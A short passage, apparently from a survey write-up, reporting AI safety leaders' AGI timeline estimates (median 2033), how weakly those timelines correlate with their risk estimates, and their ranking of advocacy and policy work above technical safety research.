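The leaders expected AGI much sooner than LEAP's panelists did, with a median date of 2033, even though their definition was harder to meet in one respect because it included physical jobs. Within the group, people with earlier dates gave only slightly higher risk estimates. The correlation was −0.25, so dates accounted for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. Every respondent's date fell between 2027 and 2045, so the survey could not show how much a date well after 2045 would lower someone's estimate.

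When the organisers asked which areas most needed more resources, the leaders favoured institutional work over technical research. The most popular choices were advocacy, policy and governance, advocacy aimed at companies, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth out of 14. A leader who thought alignment was hard might still choose advocacy, either because technical research already has enough money or because alignment looks so hard that only slowing AI down would help.
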